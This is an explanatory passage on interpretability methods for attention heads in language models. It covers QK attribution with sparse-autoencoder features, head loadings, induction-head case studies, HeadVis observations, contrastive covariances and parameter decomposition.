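The toy head that attends to nouns and the alternative head that attends to plurals and colours both give "Cats" a score of 3. The score comes entirely from the noun coordinate in the first head and from the plural coordinate in the second. Researchers can break down a trained head's scores in the same way if they can first describe the model's states in terms of features.

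Earlier methods did not explain why a model attends to a particular word. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for this prompt, a diagram of the active features and their effects on one another. They held the attention weights fixed so that these effects could be added together. The graph showed that features at the earlier "Sally" raised the probability of "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. They write that this gap made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

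### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Sparse autoencoders, which describe each state as a combination of a few learned directions, can supply these features. The encoder computes a strength $z_m$ for each of a large set of features, often millions, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $f_m$ in proportion to their strengths:

$$x=b+\sum_m z_m f_m+e$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $e$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the state that the features miss. Training penalises both the error and the strengths, so most strengths are zero at any one token.

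Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. The name is based on correlation and can be wrong. For example, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5 because of the text that followed where it was active, but it actually represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this sum to explain attention scores. They replaced the states at both positions with their features and multiplied out the result. With $M=W_Q^\top W_K$ and $z_m(i)$ for the strength of feature $m$ at position $i$, the score is

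$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big[\sum_{m,n} z_m(i)\,z_n(j)\,f_m^\top M f_n+\sum_n z_n(j)\,b^\top M f_n+\sum_m z_m(i)\,f_m^\top M b+b^\top M b\Big]+\text{error terms}$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the same feature and bias terms. Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the destination with a feature at the source. The factor $f_m^\top M f_n$ depends only on the model's weights and gives the head's general response to the pair, while the two strengths measure how much of each feature is present in this text. Kamath and colleagues call the method QK attribution. In most models, it has to approximate the normalisation with a linear map and account for how rotary encoding makes $M$ vary with distance.

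In a model without rotary encoding, the third and fourth terms are the same for every source, so softmax cancels them. The second term does affect the weights, as a preference for sources with feature $n$ regardless of what the destination contains, much like the toy head's constant query of 3.

With 100 active features at each position, a single score involves 10,000 feature pairs, and researchers usually read only the pairs that contribute most. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, lists such pairs for Qwen3-1.7B, using a related method from the research group OpenMOSS. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns feature pairs into readable rules in which one feature followed later by another makes some output feature more or less likely.

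The largest pair does not always explain the selection, because softmax compares scores across positions. Suppose a text contains the names "Sally" and "Tom", and their scores break down as follows:

| Source of the score | Sally | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Feature "name" | 4 | 4 |
| Feature "name of an aunt or uncle" | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |
| Weight, if only these two compete | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The "name" feature contributes most to Sally's score but does not affect the choice between Sally and Tom. It would help explain why the head prefers both names to a word such as "the". Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every position, including pairs that lower a score, but they have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter.

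### How much each head carried

A score also doesn't show what the head's attention was used for. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute head loadings, which divide the effect of one feature on another among the heads that carried it. For a feature $s$ at position $j$ and a feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$z_s\,z_t\,\big(f_t^\top W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}f_s\big)\,a_{ij}^{(h)}$$

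The factor in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV map turns the first feature into the second. If both strengths are 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracketed factor of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09, while a head with a weight of 0.3 and a factor of 1 has a loading of 0.3. The second head carried more despite its lower attention weight.

The formula works only between neighbouring layers. Across three layers of 12 heads, information can already take $13^3=2{,}197$ routes, because it can pass through each layer by any of the 12 heads or by the residual connection. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and tracing one layer at a time. In this approach, however, the effects of feed-forward networks are no longer linear, so the parts of an explanation that involve them may hold only for the prompt in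 question.

### "Aunt Sally" and induction heads

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each position information about the token before it.

Kamath and colleagues traced both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| Attending token | Attended token | Key features that raise the score | Feature that the heads help produce |
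|---|---|---|---|
| First "Sally" | First "Aunt" | "Title preceding a name" | "Last token was Aunt" |
| Second "Aunt" | First "Sally" | Names in general, "name of an aunt or uncle" | "Say Sally" |

In the first row, the query feature is "first name", so the heads link a name to the title before it. In the second row, the heads combine a general search for names with a narrower search for names of aunts and uncles.

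To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads computed their attention scores. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They did not change the heads' values, so the features must have affected the prediction by changing where the heads attended.

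The account of the first step is based on attributions and loadings, without a comparable intervention. It also leaves out position. In a text with several titled names, each name would have to attend to its own title, and the feature pairs described here do not explain how.

The second test probably needed so many heads because other heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start to do so. Kamath and colleagues found that when they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. Compensation makes negative results hard to interpret, because removing a head may leave a prediction unchanged even if that head normally helps produce it.

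Several feature pairs can also lead a head to attend to the same token. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". At least two separate feature pairs contribute to the head's attention to "Sue". One matches "Mary" at the destination with "token after Mary" at the source, and another matches "name of an aunt or uncle" at both positions. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little.

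Models often have many induction heads that seem to do the same job. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and found that some of these heads respond to long matching prefixes and others to short ones. These autoencoders describe what attention has moved, but they do not explain how the attention pattern formed, as Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Attention*.

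### Heads that attend to the right answer

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends almost entirely on where it attends. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The attribution graph with fixed attention showed only that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the question.

QK attribution showed that the relevant heads respond to a "correct answer" feature in the keys. Part of the response comes from the constant term on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the feature at the tokens of answer B. In two further tests, they added it at the tokens of A or C. They report that the results supported the mechanism.

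The explanation does not fully show how the model knows which answer is correct. The "correct answer" feature seems to arise from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but reconstruction error hides how information from other tokens contributes. An error term enters the calculation like any other part of the state, but it has no label and nobody can trace its source.

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues unexpectedly found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they clash. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both groups of heads, attention shifted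 from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers at intervals of 5 interacts with the 5, and the matching heads attend more than they do when 6 replaces the 5. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the banana question because it consists of attention patterns and attributions.

### What heads do on ordinary text

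A head that selects the right answer to a multiple-choice question may have a different or wider role in other text, because few texts contain such questions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the answer-selection head with an interactive tool that combines QK attribution with examples from a broad range of text. None of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. The head also responded to features in sentiment classification and dialogue, and generally seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat.

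In the residual stream, these markers of relevance are nearly perpendicular to one another, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The head therefore keeps the information that something is relevant but discards the kind of relevance. Luger and colleagues think this is a single behaviour, but they looked at only a few examples and say they are not fully convinced.

HeadVis also found an induction head that matches rhymes. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest feature pair matches an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's OV map then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would copy a word, so the looser matching lies entirely in the QK map. Other heads match words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The usual test on repeated tokens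 misses such heads, which may explain the low score of L5H8 in GPT-2 small. The evidence for rhyme matching comes from attention patterns and attributions, without a test that changes the features.

Some heads have several unrelated behaviours. One early head attends from the end of a year to its beginning (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776"), from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to the previous one. The attributions suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in turn, it attended strongly only up to 1986. The attributions correctly broke down individual scores but did not reveal the head's actual rule.

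In another case, the attended token itself was almost irrelevant. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The largest feature pair was "Ivory Coast" at the destination and "Zambian" at the source. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features there, at the position of "a", where they could contribute to the later head's keys.

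Luger and colleagues suspected that the head avoids pairing a country with its own places, and tested this in two ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" | Attention to "a" falls from 0.87 to 0.08 |
| Replace it with each of 51 other African countries | Median attention of 0.27 |
| List four cities from a country and one foreign city, in 185 sentences | The country attends most to the foreign city 98% of the time |

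These tests change the text, so they show that the choice of country affects attention, but not that the "Zambian" feature causes the effect. The head's geometry supports the explanation. A country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, and the head's projections change this to −0.47 between query and keys. The figure is close to zero for cities in other countries. But many of the head's examples on ordinary text do not clearly fit the pattern.

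Luger and colleagues note that HeadVis, which examines one pair of tokens at a time, would not detect a rule such as "attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B". A head could follow such a rule simply by giving A a higher score than B.

### Finding a subspace without a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder limits QK attribution to the features it has learned. Two other methods avoid this dependence but have requirements of their own:

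| Method | What researchers need first | What they obtain |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | A trained dictionary of features | The feature pairs behind one score |
| Contrastive covariances | A feature to look for, and examples that differ in it | The query and key directions in which a head compares that feature |
| Parameter decomposition | A trained decomposition of the weight matrices | The parts of the weights behind a score |

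Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a query $q$ and two kinds of key. The key $k^+$ matches the query on the chosen feature and $k^-$ does not, while everything else stays the same. They average the products of queries and keys over many examples and subtract:

$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

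Anything that affects both averages equally cancels. For example, suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional head is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second records something unrelated that is correlated between queries and keys. Then

$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the category coordinate remains. In general, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that encode the feature in queries and in keys, and the number of large singular values gives its rank.

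Lee and colleagues first tried the method on small attention heads trained to match two known hidden variables. The method recovered the rank of each variable when the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, it stored the variables in overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them cleanly.

They then examined heads in Llama 3.1 8B that attend to items of a requested category in a list. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1, so together they took up five of the head's 128 dimensions. Swapping the keys' coordinates in this subspace moved attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, much more than the same swap in a random five-dimensional subspace. But some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use something else.

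In a second task, the model was given the box that held each of nine objects and had to name the box that held one of them. The heads used a subspace of rank 2 or 3 for the order of the objects and one of rank 9 or 10 for their identity. Changing either subspace alone moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

Lee and colleagues also use these subspaces to divide up an attention score. They split each query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and multiply each part by the key. The remainder gives the part of the score that the two features don't explain, which is clearly visible in their example. Where the subspaces overlap, the split depends on which feature is removed first. The main drawback is that researchers have to know which features to look for. They could use the method to confirm that a head compares categories, but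 it would not have led them to the rhyme or the Zambian feature.

### One behaviour across several heads

All these methods take the attention head as their unit, although a behaviour may extend over several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead divide the weights of the model into small pieces. Each piece is a matrix of rank one, which measures the state along one direction and writes the result along another:

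$$W_Q\approx\sum_c u_c\,g_c^\top,\qquad W_K\approx\sum_{c'} u'_{c'}\,g_{c'}'^\top$$

Training favours pieces of which only a few matter for any given token, and requires that the model still works when any combination of the others is weakened or removed. Substituting the pieces into the score gives a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{c,c'}(g_c\cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^\top R_{j-i}\,u'_{c'}\big)\,(g'_{c'}\cdot x_j)$$

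This resembles QK attribution, but the pairs are made of weights instead of features of the state, and the rotation $R_{j-i}$ includes the effect of distance. Each piece can also span all the heads in a layer, with the same direction $g_c$ for every head and a separate part of $u_c$ for each.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. One head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it the previous-token head. But a single pair of pieces, active at almost every token, raises the scores of nearby tokens in several heads. When they removed the query piece of this pair, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces made almost no difference. The intervention shows that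 these heads share one mechanism for attending to recent tokens.

The benefit of sharing it across heads is less certain. The heads' OV maps appear to read mostly different subspaces, which would let the layer carry more information about the previous token than one head could. This evidence comes from comparing weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as weak.

Jermyn and colleagues found a related sign in an 18-layer model. They trained two replacements for an attention layer, one in which each feature could use any mixture of heads and one in which each feature had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They took this as evidence that attention features are spread over several heads, just as superposition spreads features over neurons. Luger and colleagues later wrote that there was still no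 confirmed example of this in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together, and the previous-token head doesn't qualify because it is easy to interpret by itself.

Parameter decomposition also shows that a model does not always use a feature that researchers can read from its activity. One query piece responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it usually matters only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". A researcher who looked only at the piece's activity might conclude that the model uses it at every linking verb. In "the contract was invalid", the piece is active at "was", but no key matches it, so it barely affects the attention weights. Whether a piece matters is an estimate from a network trained to predict which pieces the model can do without, not the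 result of a separate removal test for every token.

The decomposition is incomplete, because the pieces it marks as important leave out some of what the model uses to select tokens. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and the sum of all the pieces has a loss of 2.72. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces judged to matter at each token, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The predictions also broke down when an optimiser searched long enough for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces.
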